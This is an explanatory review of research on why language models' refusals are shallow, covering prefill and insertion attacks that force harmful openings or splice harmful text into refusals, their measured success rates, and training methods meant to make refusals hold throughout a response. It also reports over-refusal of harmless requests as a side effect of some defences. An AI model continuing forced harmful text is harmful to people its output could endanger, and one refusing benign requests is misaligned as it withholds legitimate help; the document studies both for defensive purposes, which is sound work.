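# Keeping a language model's safety decision in force throughout a response: methods, design problems and tests

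## What it means for a safety decision to persist

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models to answer most requests and refuse some, such as a request for help stealing from an employer. Many of the models researchers have examined choose between answering and refusing within the first few words of the response, and later words can undo that choice. A safety decision persists if the model's choice to refuse or comply remains correct at every point in the response, even after someone has tampered with the text. The choice may therefore need to change. For example, a model that starts to answer an innocent question should stop if the answer becomes dangerous.

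### How a model writes

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that they add up to one. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result.

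Whoever runs the model can change the probabilities by dividing every logit by a number called the temperature before the softmax. In the same toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, while a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. A refusal is therefore likely but not guaranteed. If a model gives the opening of a refusal a probability of 98%, about one response in fifty will start some other way, and a different temperature can change that rate without any change to the model.

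Each new token depends on the request and the response so far, and nothing in the response marks which tokens the model chose. In a prefill attack, someone else writes the opening of the response, and the model continues from it much as it would from its own. This tendency to continue the course a response has already taken is called autoregressive consistency. It can't simply be removed, because a model without it would not write coherent paragraphs.

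A language model converts incoming tokens into outgoing logits through a stack of layers, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more. As Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Transformers* (2025), each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, using only that token and the ones before it. These lists are the model's hidden states. Researchers with access to a model's internals can record them and examine what information they carry, and so study the model's leaning towards refusal separately from the words it produces.

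### How training teaches refusal

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. It gains a great deal of knowledge, some of it dangerous, but no particular habit of refusing. That habit comes from finetuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples.

In supervised finetuning, each example pairs a request with the response the developer wants. At each point in that response, training raises the probability of the correct next token, given the request and the correct tokens so far. Jurafsky and Martin, in *Post-training* (2025), describe work by Bianchi and colleagues, who collected harmful questions, had a language model write safe answers to them and checked the answers by hand. Mixing just 500 of these examples into a large general dataset made models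 substantially less harmful.

In preference training, the developer supplies a request and two possible responses, one marked as better, and training makes the model more likely to give the better one. Jurafsky and Martin give an example for the question "How can I embezzle money?" The better response says that embezzling is a felony and declines to help, while the other begins with advice to create fake expense reports.

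Supervised finetuning and preference training by reinforcement learning both teach a model little about what to do once a response has gone wrong. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Supervised finetuning rarely includes examples that start to help with a crime and then refuse, because people don't naturally write them. Preference training scores responses that the model itself produces. Once the model opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it produces almost no harmful openings for training to penalise.

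Safety-trained models learn a small stock of opening phrases for refusals. Qi and colleagues tested models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues call the underlying condition shallow safety alignment, meaning safety training that changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of a response.

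Two measures of error are common in this field. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that obtain harmful output. Some researchers also use the term when they give the model harmful requests without trying to trick it. Over-refusal is refusing or interrupting a harmless request, and *AlphaAlign* (2025) lists it among the common faults of safety-trained models. A low ASR means little without an over-refusal rate, since a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero.

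### The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis

In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, Li and Kim (2026) hypothesize that safety training teaches a model only an implicit two-way choice between fulfilling and refusing a request, and a simple refusal mechanism that draws on a few stock phrasings. They reason that a model able to fulfil a malicious request must already have the knowledge and skill to do so, which means safety training doesn't need to supply them.

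The idea narrows an older one, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly selects a style of answer. The broader claim is hard to test because a model that fails a maths problem might lack the knowledge or might have structured its answer badly, and the failure alone doesn't show which. The claim also lacked a precise definition until *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) supplied one, based on the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance on a task. The paper finds that later training can shrink that length from megabytes or gigabytes to under a kilobyte. Its experiments cover mathematics, translation and instruction following, so they support the safety version only by analogy.

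Li and Kim use "reasoning direction" for the model's inclination to fulfil or refuse a request, a slightly unfortunate term because the inclination may involve hardly any reasoning. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that when researchers switched off the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that mattered most for reasoning, performance fell on reasoning tasks but barely changed on the safety task. The paper concludes that refusal doesn't rest on an understanding of why a request is harmful. But it also notes that the safety task was much easier, which might be enough to explain the difference.

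A more basic objection to the refuse-or-comply framing comes from work on agents, which are models that take actions such as deleting files or accounts. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that an agent's safety depends on whether it did the task, whether it stayed within the authority the user granted and whether it resisted hostile control. A refuse-or-comply score omits authority and combines the other two into a single binary value. This objection seems right for agents. For a model that only writes text, refuse-or-comply is still a workable description of the main choice, though it doesn't allow for a partial answer.

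### Looking for the choice in the hidden states

To test the hypothesis, Li and Kim needed pairs of models that differed in safety training and little else. They could not pair public chat models with their pretrained versions, because those differ in helpfulness as well as safety. So they built their own pairs from Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Llama3.1-8B. They made the "unaligned" model in each pair by finetuning on LIMA, a set of about a thousand instruction-following examples, after removing 13 that touched on safety. They then finetuned that model on a safety dataset called Alert to make the "aligned" one.

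The training reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 99–100% in the unaligned models to 2.1–3.1% in the aligned ones, with no loss of general helpfulness. Those figures come from a keyword test that counts any response without a recognisable refusal as a successful attack. When a separate safety model judged the same outputs, the unaligned Llama3.1 had an ASR of 80% instead of 99%, so any report of an ASR should name the judge.

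The experiment itself compared three inputs:

- a harmful request alone;
- the same request followed by the opening of a refusal ("Sorry, I can't...");
- the same request followed by the opening of a compliant answer ("Here's how...").

Li and Kim recorded hidden states and measured the cosine distance between those of the bare request and those of each extended version. Cosine distance depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. If safety training teaches a direction, in an aligned model the bare request should be closer to the version that refuses, and in an unaligned model it should be closer to the version that complies.

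This pattern appeared in all three model families, on both AdvBench and HEx-PHI. In the aligned model, the gap between the two distances was large from the earliest layers onwards, whereas in the unaligned model it was smaller and built up gradually over roughly the first eight layers.

Li and Kim describe this evidence as "necessary but not enough", since safety training may make subtler changes that their hypothesis misses. The caution is warranted for two further reasons. First, a model that has just been trained for nine passes over a dataset of refusals is about to write something like "Sorry", and its hidden state might resemble that of a text containing "Sorry" for that reason alone. The distance between hidden states can't show whether the model has judged the request or is only anticipating a familiar phrase. Second, the hypothesis covers every generation step, but the plotted measurements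 stop after about ten tokens, so they are evidence only about how a response begins.

### From choosing to maintaining

Attackers can get harmful text out of models that refuse a plain request. Li and Kim take this to mean that current training keeps a model's reasoning in the right direction for only a limited number of tokens. In their extended version of the hypothesis, safety training teaches a model to "choose and maintain the correct reasoning direction at each generation step". The model would evaluate the request and everything written so far before producing each token, and choose its direction again.

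This is a specification, and the paper contains no method for meeting it. On the project page for *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim acknowledge that the work offers no specific solution to such attacks, and add that sophisticated ones may also require defences outside the model. In NC State's announcement, *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, Li calls for techniques that let models "continuously re-evaluate and re-select their reasoning direction". The ICLR paper does cite one study as explicit validation of the idea, *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (2025), which trains an explicit safe-or-unsafe classification into the model. Li and Kim also wrote that study.

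Two recent results appear to conflict on whether a model still has the information it needs to re-evaluate a request partway through its response. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) reports that harmful and safe requests are easy to tell apart in the hidden states before the response begins. After someone forces a compliant opening, the two groups merge, and a simple classifier trained on the starting states does only slightly better than chance. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a strong safety signal returns at any point in a harmful response if the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn are inserted there. These results can both be true, because a classifier trained on the starting states can miss the signal if the model later represents it differently. Its failure therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the information. The more hopeful reading is that the model can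 still recognise harm partway through a response but isn't using that information.

### Three requirements that pull against each other

"Maintain the correct direction" contains three demands, and the phrase "fake expense reports" can illustrate all of them.

When a model has good reason to refuse a request, it must keep refusing throughout its response. Suppose a user asks how to embezzle money and the model starts to decline, but someone who can edit the response inserts a sentence recommending fake expense reports. The model should then refuse to go further, even though the most natural continuation would be another recommendation.

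A model that has begun to comply with a request must stop complying if its response becomes harmful. Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a bookkeeper steals from her firm, and the model rightly agrees to write it. By the fourth paragraph, the bookkeeper is explaining, in usable detail, how to get fake expense reports past the controls of a real accounting program. The request hasn't changed and the opening was fine, so a decision made at the first token can't catch this. Li and Kim argue that training on examples with a single early reversal would struggle here too, because harmful content can appear several times, in the middle of a response or near its end.

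A model that has decided to answer a harmless request must not start refusing partway through. Suppose a shop owner asks how to tell whether an employee is embezzling. Any good answer mentions fake expense reports, probably more than once, and the model should still finish it. If the model stops halfway and apologizes, the owner gets half an answer and doesn't know what was wrong with the question.

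A model can easily satisfy one of these at the expense of another. If it never revisits its first decision, it will finish the shop owner's answer but also the bookkeeper's instructions. Stopping at the first suspicious phrase would prevent the second outcome, but it would also cut off the shop owner's answer. Li and Kim reject immediate stopping because it may cause the model to refuse too many benign requests.

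Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a check wrongly flags harmless text one time in a thousand and runs after every token of a 500-token answer. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require an error rate of around one in 50,000 per check. The true chance should be lower than 39% because neighbouring checks read almost the same text, so their errors are not independent. A designer can also wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but if the first alarm was right, the model writes more harmful text in the meantime.

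## Finding where a model's decision gives way, and why

Before trying to make a model's safety decision last, a developer needs to find out where it fails. One method compares the safety-trained ("aligned") model with the pretrained ("base") model it came from to find the tokens where they differ. Another puts harmful text into the response and checks whether the model still refuses. Both need more access than an ordinary user has. The comparison requires next-token probabilities from both models, and inserting text requires control over the model's side of the conversation. Anyone running a downloadable ("open-weight") model has that control, and some commercial services allow it.

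### Comparing a model with its base

Qi and colleagues paired each harmful request in HEx-PHI with a harmful answer, which they got from a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused. They gave an aligned model and its base model the same request and the same first part of the answer, then compared the two models' probabilities for the next token. Their measure was Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

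D(k) = Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

P(v) is the aligned model's probability that the kth token is v, given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. Q(v) is the base model's probability for the same token in the same position, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the aligned model assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

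Suppose only two next words are possible, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer. If the aligned model gives the refusal word a probability of 0.98 and the base model gives it 0.10, D is about 2.16 (using natural logarithms). If, further into a harmful answer, the aligned model gives the refusal word 0.05 and the base model gives it 0.04, D is about 0.001, so safety training has made almost no difference at that point.

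The real models showed the same contrast. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, KL divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts the next word much as its base model would.

Qi and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They forced base models, which had received no safety training, to begin their responses to HEx-PHI requests with a refusal phrase, and asked GPT-4 to judge what followed. The share of harmful responses fell steeply:

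| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A five-word opening can make an unaligned model look safe. Counting refusals to harmful requests is therefore not enough to distinguish a model whose safety decision lasts from one that has only learned to begin with a refusal.

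Forcing a response to begin with the five words doesn't limit refusals to the requests that warrant them. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) forced a refusal opening on Llama-3.1-8B, and a judge rated 99.0% of its responses to AdvBench as safe. But the refusal rate on two sets of harmless requests rose from 10.0% to 29.0% and from 11.0% to 23.7%. The method was also less reliable on the harmful requests in Sorry-Bench, where 74.5% of responses were rated safe.

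KL divergence is a limited diagnostic because text often becomes easier to predict as it goes on, so two models might agree more at later positions whatever their training. Predictability can't fully explain a fall in divergence, though, because the divergence doesn't always fall. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that a model trained to reason about safety kept a high KL divergence from its base throughout its responses on safety data, and a low one on general data. The general data is a useful control, since a high divergence on both would be little evidence of a change specific to safety.

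A high curve doesn't prove that a model is safe either. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before committing to a reply. Both the aligned model and an unaligned one diverge sharply from the base model at the first token and remain apart from it. Much of that gap reflects a difference in response format, since the base model starts answering immediately.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a more direct measure. At each position in an unsafe response, it subtracts the aligned model's log probability for the actual next token from the unaligned model's. A positive result means that the aligned model makes that token less likely. Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 for the paper's baseline models, equivalent to making each unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 for models trained with the paper's own method. This measure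 does distinguish making a token less likely from making it more likely, but it still depends on the exact wording, since a model could avoid the word "fake" and write "false" instead.

### Refusal at increasing depth

Comparing probabilities shows where a decision is likely to be weak, but a tester has to make the model continue from harmful text to see whether the decision fails.

*Any-Depth Alignment* tested whether models refuse partway through a harmful response, over a much greater range of lengths than earlier work. Its researchers collected long harmful answers, averaging more than 3,500 tokens, from a GPT model they had deliberately misaligned. They cut each answer off after a chosen number of tokens, called the generation depth, and presented that piece to another model as the start of its own response. The depths ranged from zero to 2,500 tokens. They counted a refusal if a refusal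 phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens.

Several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, refused almost every AdvBench request at depth zero but fewer than 10% at a depth of 25 tokens, which is roughly one long sentence. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2025, fell more slowly but was below 25% at 100 tokens. At greater depths it fell to between about 0% and 15%, depending on the set of requests. Google's Gemma-2-9b-it had refusal rates between 0% and 1.3% across four sets of requests by 500 tokens.

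Searching for refusal phrases is a crude test. It records a failure even when a model refuses at the sixtieth token, or when it finishes the harmful sentence and then changes the subject. So the curves could overstate the harm.

Newer results with a better judge suggest that they don't overstate it by much. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, let models write up to 512 further tokens and had a classifier decide whether the new text carried out the harmful request. They used one short forced opening and one of 500 tokens. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, the undefended models had these ASRs:

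| Model | No forced opening | Short opening | 500-token opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B-IT | 0.0% | 82.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 77.3% | 91.7% |

The short opening accounts for most of the effect, including almost 83 of the 92 percentage points for Gemma 4. The newer models are no more resistant to the attack than Llama-3.1, although they did slightly better without it. However, all three models are small, and Yang and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning mode.

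Larger models have the same weakness. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open-weight models from six providers on 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried 23 kinds of prefilled opening, each in five versions, and counted an attempt as successful only if two separate judges rated the response as seriously helpful. When one success in the 115 attempts was enough to count a request, the attack success rate approached 100% for nearly every model. It was still 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the recent large models. Within a model family, larger models were generally no better protected than smaller ones.

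Repeated attempts give an attacker a large advantage even without a forced opening. When Struppek and colleagues sent each plain request 115 times, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. A more informative comparison is the attack success rate of the single best kind of opening, which was 74% on GLM-4.7 and over 90% on Kimi-K2-Thinking.

Struppek and colleagues' results also show that the kind of opening matters, as well as its depth. A generic phrase of agreement succeeded only 19.6% of the time on average across six large models, while the best kind of opening averaged 73.7%. They left a systematic study of length to future work. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) varied the length, using between 5 and 25 tokens of an affirmative opening, and found an average attack success rate of 49.6% across five undefended models. *Any-Depth Alignment*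 found a much more severe, near-total collapse at 25 tokens. The two papers used different models, openings and judges, so there is no single number of tokens at which a safety decision fails.

None of these experiments includes the strongest commercial models of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 is the only closed model with a depth curve, and it is more than a year old.

### Planting harm inside a refusal

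Given these curves, ensuring that nobody can stop the model from starting with "I can't help with that" might be enough to keep the rest of the response safe. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with an insertion attack in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*.

The researchers paired each harmful request with a complete refusal and a harmful answer. They cut the refusal at a random point, added the first few tokens of the harmful answer and asked the model to continue. The embezzlement refusal interrupted by advice on fake expense reports is an example of this attack. A prefill attack is the special case where the cut comes at the very start of the refusal.

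On HEx-PHI, the attack succeeded more than 75% of the time against both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it, and it generally succeeded more often when the inserted span was longer. Inserting even ten harmful tokens could turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

Lyu and colleagues ran both attacks on a Llama-2-7B-Chat model that they had trained further on ordinary refusals. With 25 harmful tokens, the attack success rate was 76.6% when the tokens came partway through a refusal and 75.3% when they came at the start. With 100 tokens, the rates were 85.8% and 84.3%. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, so putting a refusal before the harmful tokens gave no measurable protection.

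The test counts an attack as successful if no refusal keyword appears in the next 50 tokens, so a harmless change of subject would also count. The experiment discards the rest of the refusal, so the harmful span always comes last in the text. The published rates combine all the cutting points, so they don't show whether attacks succeed less often after a long refusal than after a short one. Despite these limitations, the results suggest that a safe opening doesn't guarantee that the rest of the response will be safe.

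### A tendency to carry on

Lyu and colleagues trace both kinds of failure to autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue a response the way it began. Their formal definition is stricter, requiring that the rest of the response become almost certain once enough of it is in place. A base model has autoregressive consistency on a dataset if, for any small number ε, there is a position after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.

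The informal version has good support. In the HEx-PHI experiment, base models continued a refusal when given its first few words, and safety training can't explain this because they have had none. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) finds that forced openings also sharply reduce a base model's refusals. It attributes this to the model's ordinary attention between tokens, which keeps the response consistent with the opening. When the experimenters blocked the early part of the response from attending to the forced opening, refusal rose by 21 percentage points. Blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere didn't have this effect. The 21-point increase leaves a lot of harmful continuation unexplained, so this attention is probably only part of the cause.

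The same paper reports that the model represents a request as harmful just as strongly during a prefill attack as when it refuses. If this was measured at the request's tokens, it has to be true, because later tokens can't change the hidden states of earlier ones. The finding is useful for designing a monitor, but it doesn't show that the model still represents the request as harmful while writing the response.

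Yang and colleagues tracked the signals through the response itself using the Jacobian lens, a method that translates a hidden state into the words it makes more likely. They looked for words associated with refusal ("sorry", "cannot") and with harm ("illegal", "dangerous"). Both signals weakened as the forced opening grew. By its end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level seen in harmless conversations, while the harm signal was still above that level. So a model can carry some information that the text is harmful and continue it anyway. This finding relies on word lists to represent the concepts, but it fits the behaviour in the depth tests well.

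### Why training might leave later tokens alone

Lyu and colleagues make a second and more ambitious claim. Autoregressive consistency, they argue, also explains why safety training becomes shallow to begin with.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. In supervised finetuning, the loss on each token is −log p, where p is the model's probability for the correct token. The gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and a larger gradient produces a larger adjustment. If z is the correct token's logit and S is the sum of *e* raised to every logit in the vocabulary, the loss is log S − z. Its derivative with respect to z is p − 1, so the gradient at that logit has size 1 − p.

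Suppose we train a base model to answer the embezzlement question with "I can't help you embezzle money". The model might give the first token, "I", a probability of 0.2, because many other openings are plausible, so the gradient on that token's logit has size 0.8. After "I can't help you embezz", it might give "le" a probability of 0.99, so the gradient on that token's logit has size 0.01. The first gradient is 80 times as large. If most later tokens are as predictable as "le", training will mainly teach the model how to begin its answer.

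The theorem turns this into a statement about the whole of training. It starts from the strict definition, under which every late token has a probability above 1 − ε. The steps are as follows:

1. The softmax Jacobian is a table showing how each token's probability responds to each logit. When one token has nearly all the probability, every entry is small, and the squares of the entries add up to less than 2ε.
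2. Assume that the logits' sensitivity to the parameters never exceeds some constant C. The sensitivity of the late probabilities to the parameters is then below C√(2ε).
3. Dividing by the token's probability turns this into a limit on its contribution to the loss gradient, C√(2ε)/(1 − ε). A small ε makes this small.
4. A training step therefore barely changes the late probabilities. They remain close to 1, so the argument applies again at the next step, with a slightly larger ε.

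After a fixed number of steps, the model's predictions at late positions are still within a chosen distance of the base model's. The same reasoning applies to direct preference optimization (DPO).

The theorem "Shallow alignment from autoregressive consistency" proves less than its name might suggest. It shows that late positions change little, but it assumes that early positions learn to refuse. Its upper limit on the learning rate also tightens as the number of steps rises, which caps the total distance the parameters can move. If early positions are about as sensitive to the parameters as late ones, a strict cap could also prevent early positions from learning to refuse.

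### The assumption against the measurements

A bigger problem is that late tokens may not be almost certain. Lyu and colleagues tested this on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5.

They describe this as evidence for a "soft" version of their assumption, pointing out that an exact-token probability of 0.5 is high for ordinary prose because there are usually several ways to say the same thing. This is a fair defence of the tendency, but it doesn't make the theorem's bound useful. Setting ε to 0.5 gives a limit of 1 in the first step. The squared entries of a softmax Jacobian always add up to less than 1, however uncertain the model is, so the bound contains no information at the measured probabilities.

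The gap between early and late tokens in the simple logit example also becomes much smaller. The gradient on a token's own logit has size 1 − p, so if late tokens have an average p of 0.5, their average gradient is 0.5, whatever the mix of predictable and surprising tokens. No token's gradient on its own logit can exceed 1, so on this measure an early token's gradient is at most about twice that of an average late token. A refusal of 300 tokens also has far more late tokens than early ones.

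Real gradients can still be uneven, because they also depend on how the parameters affect the logits. Qi and colleagues measured the full gradient at each position while finetuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and found that it was much larger for the first few tokens. But they were training the model to stop refusing, and the aligned model gave harmful openings a very low probability, so large gradients there are expected. A base model learning to refuse may start from less extreme probabilities.

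### Rival explanations

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also holds that gradients concentrate on early tokens, but attributes this to position. Later tokens depend on a longer stretch of text than early ones, so their training signal becomes more diluted as it passes through attention. The two explanations differ on what happens when a surprising token appears late in a response. The token should produce a large gradient if the model's confidence determines gradient size, but a small one if position does. Qi and colleagues found that models can learn to refuse after a harmful passage when their training examples include such refusals, which supports the confidence explanation.

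Qi and colleagues also point out that training data almost never shows a refusal following harmful text. This explanation doesn't require small gradients, because a model could learn a great deal from the two-hundredth token of a refusal and still learn only how to continue refusals. For supervised finetuning, it seems simpler and better supported than the explanation based on small gradients.

This argument works less well for DPO, where the worse response in a pair can be a complete harmful answer, so training does push against harmful text at late positions. Lyu and colleagues' argument is more useful here, and the DPO formula may provide a further reason. It multiplies the gradient for each pair by a weight that starts at one half and shrinks towards zero as the model comes to favour the better response more strongly than the base model did, whichever tokens produce that preference. If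 the openings alone separate the two responses widely enough, the weight becomes small and the later tokens receive little further training. A setting called β controls how quickly the weight falls.

The accounts based on confidence and on missing data both give reason to try training on examples in which a refusal begins after a passage of harmful text. These examples supply the missing data, and because the model gives the opening of a refusal low probability at that point, they also produce a large gradient at a late position.

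## Training a model to return to refusal from any point

Since 2024, researchers have developed several methods for training a model to refuse after a passage of harmful text. The methods differ mainly in where they place the harmful text and where that text comes from.

### Examples that begin badly

The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Qi and colleagues point out that a model can bring this product to zero by never producing the first token, even if it would be certain to write the rest once someone else supplied that token. For the safety decision to last, the model must also be unlikely to continue the answer, however much of it is already written.

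Their recipe uses sets of three texts: a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. It cuts the harmful answer after k tokens and trains the model to write the refusal from there. For the embezzlement question, the response in such a "safety recovery example" might read "First, create fake expense reports I can't help you embezzle money". The loss is:

L = α · E[−log p(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + (1 − α) · E[−log p(y′ | x′)]

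E is the average over the training data. The α term covers only the words of the refusal, so training never rewards the model for writing the harmful words that precede it. The other term covers harmless requests x′, paired with the answers y′ that the model gave before this training, to discourage changes in its ordinary behaviour. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2.

They set k to zero half the time, which produces an ordinary refusal, and otherwise picked k uniformly at random from 1 to 100. So only a quarter of the draws had more than 50 harmful tokens before the refusal, and none had more than 100.

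Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these sets reduced the ASR of a five-token prefill attack from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of a 40-token one from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model also became more resistant to attacks that were not in the training data. On HEx-PHI, the ASR of a decoding attack, which changes only how the software samples tokens, fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The ASR of GCG, which uses the model's weights to find a string of text that undermines refusal, fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. These results support the idea that several attacks exploit the same weakness, although GCG still succeeded almost one time in five.

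### A chance to refuse at every token

A recovery example contains one switch from harm to refusal. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan et al., 2024) argues that this gives the model too little practice at switching. In the paper's test, Llama-3-70B-Instruct refused 441 of 800 attack queries within the first five tokens of its response and only two after that. A decision made that early can be based only on the request, which may not reveal what the answer will contain.

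Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training, adds a second term to the loss:

L = −log p(r | x, first k tokens of h) − Σ log p("sorry" | x, first t tokens of h)

The prefix term trains the model on a recovery example in which the harmful answer can be cut at any point. The "sorry" term trains the model to write "sorry" next at every position t in the same answer. A 200-token harmful answer therefore gives the model one example of switching to refusal under the prefix term and 200 under the "sorry" term. Only the prefix term trains the model on what to write after the apology.

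Yuan and colleagues trained pretrained Llama 3 and Mistral models on 60,000 general examples and 3,000 harmful requests, then judged the responses to six attacks by hand. Three of the attacks show what each term contributes. The completion attack requires control over the chat formatting and tests whether a model still refuses when a request arrives as plain text to be continued. The code attack needs only ordinary access and hides the request in a programming task, so the harm becomes apparent as the model fills in the code. In PAIR, which also needs only ordinary access, another language model keeps rewording the request. The ASRs for Llama-3-70B were:

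| Safety training | Completion attack | Code attack | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 95.0% | 86.0% | 76.0% |
| With the prefix term | 25.0% | 88.0% | 78.0% |
| With the "sorry" term | 5.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| With both | 4.0% | 21.5% | 24.0% |

Harmful prefixes alone reduced the completion attack's success rate to 25.0%, from 90.5% according to the paper's text or 95.0% according to its tables. They did nothing against the code attack or PAIR. The "sorry" term helped against all three attacks. Training on the same safe and harmful responses with DPO didn't help against the code attack, so including harmful answers in the data isn't enough.

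The trained models did refuse later in their responses. In safe responses, 50% to 55% of refusal words came after the start with the variants of the new method, compared with 20% with ordinary safety training. Models trained with the "sorry" term placed a refusal word beyond the 30th token in 22.3% of responses. A late refusal is less useful if harmful instructions come before it, so Yuan and colleagues also applied a stricter test that failed any response containing a harmful step. The attack success rates barely changed, which means the model usually refused before giving any instructions.

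The ASRs were lower partly because the model had become more likely to refuse any request. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, over-refusal rose from 18.8% with ordinary safety training to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data brought it down to 18.0%, while the average ASR across the six attacks rose only from 8.8% to 13.2%. The ASR for ordinary safety training was 70.6%, so most of the improvement remained when over-refusal was no worse than before. The 18.0% probably understates over-refusal, though, because the extra training examples came from the same collection as the test questions.

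### Training on the worst interruption

Recovery examples put the harmful text at the start of a response, so a model might learn to recover only there. Lyu and colleagues put it inside refusals instead, and choose the position that gives the current model the most trouble. Their method, worst-insertion training, has four steps:

1. Cut a refusal at 32 random points and add the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each. This gives 32 disturbed responses.
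2. For each one, calculate the average log probability per token that the model gives to the next stretch of the harmful answer. Do the same for four short refusal openings and keep the highest result.
3. Subtract the refusal score from the harm score, and select the disturbed response with the largest difference.
4. Train the model to write the original refusal from that point.

Suppose one disturbed response has a harm score of −0.4 and a refusal score of −3.0, while another has scores of −1.0 and −1.5. The differences are 2.6 and 0.5, so the model trains on the first response, where it favors continuing the harm over refusing much more strongly. As the model improves there, a different position may come to have the largest difference. Ordinary helpful examples receive half the weight in the overall loss.

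Lyu and colleagues compared this method with prefix training, a version of Qi and colleagues' recipe that always uses 50 harmful tokens. The ASRs on HEx-PHI for harmful spans of 25 and 100 tokens were:

| Model | Training | Insertion, 25 | Insertion, 100 | Prefill, 25 | Prefill, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Prefix | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Worst insertion | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |
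| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Prefix | 18.3% | 35.3% | 1.3% | 29.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Worst insertion | 1.9% | 10.4% | 1.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | Prefix | 13.2% | 24.8% | 7.1% | 22.6% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | Worst insertion | 0.3% | 6.6% | 13.8% | 29.2% |

Prefix training partly carries over to insertion attacks. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, its 18.4% is far below the 76.6% left by training on ordinary refusals. Training on insertions works much better against insertion attacks, but on Gemma it does worse than prefix training against prefill attacks. Worst-insertion training picks its cutting points from the whole length of a refusal, so the model seldom practises recovering from harmful text at the very beginning. Mixing both kinds of example might fix this, though Lyu and colleagues didn't test a mixture and don't present their method as finished.

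Neither method works well on prefills longer than those it trained on. Both trained on 50 harmful tokens, and prefill attacks with 100 tokens succeeded at least 20% of the time on every model. The harmful answers in *Any-Depth Alignment* ran to thousands of tokens. Varying the length, as Qi and colleagues do, seems sensible, and it would be natural to extend the range well past 100 tokens.

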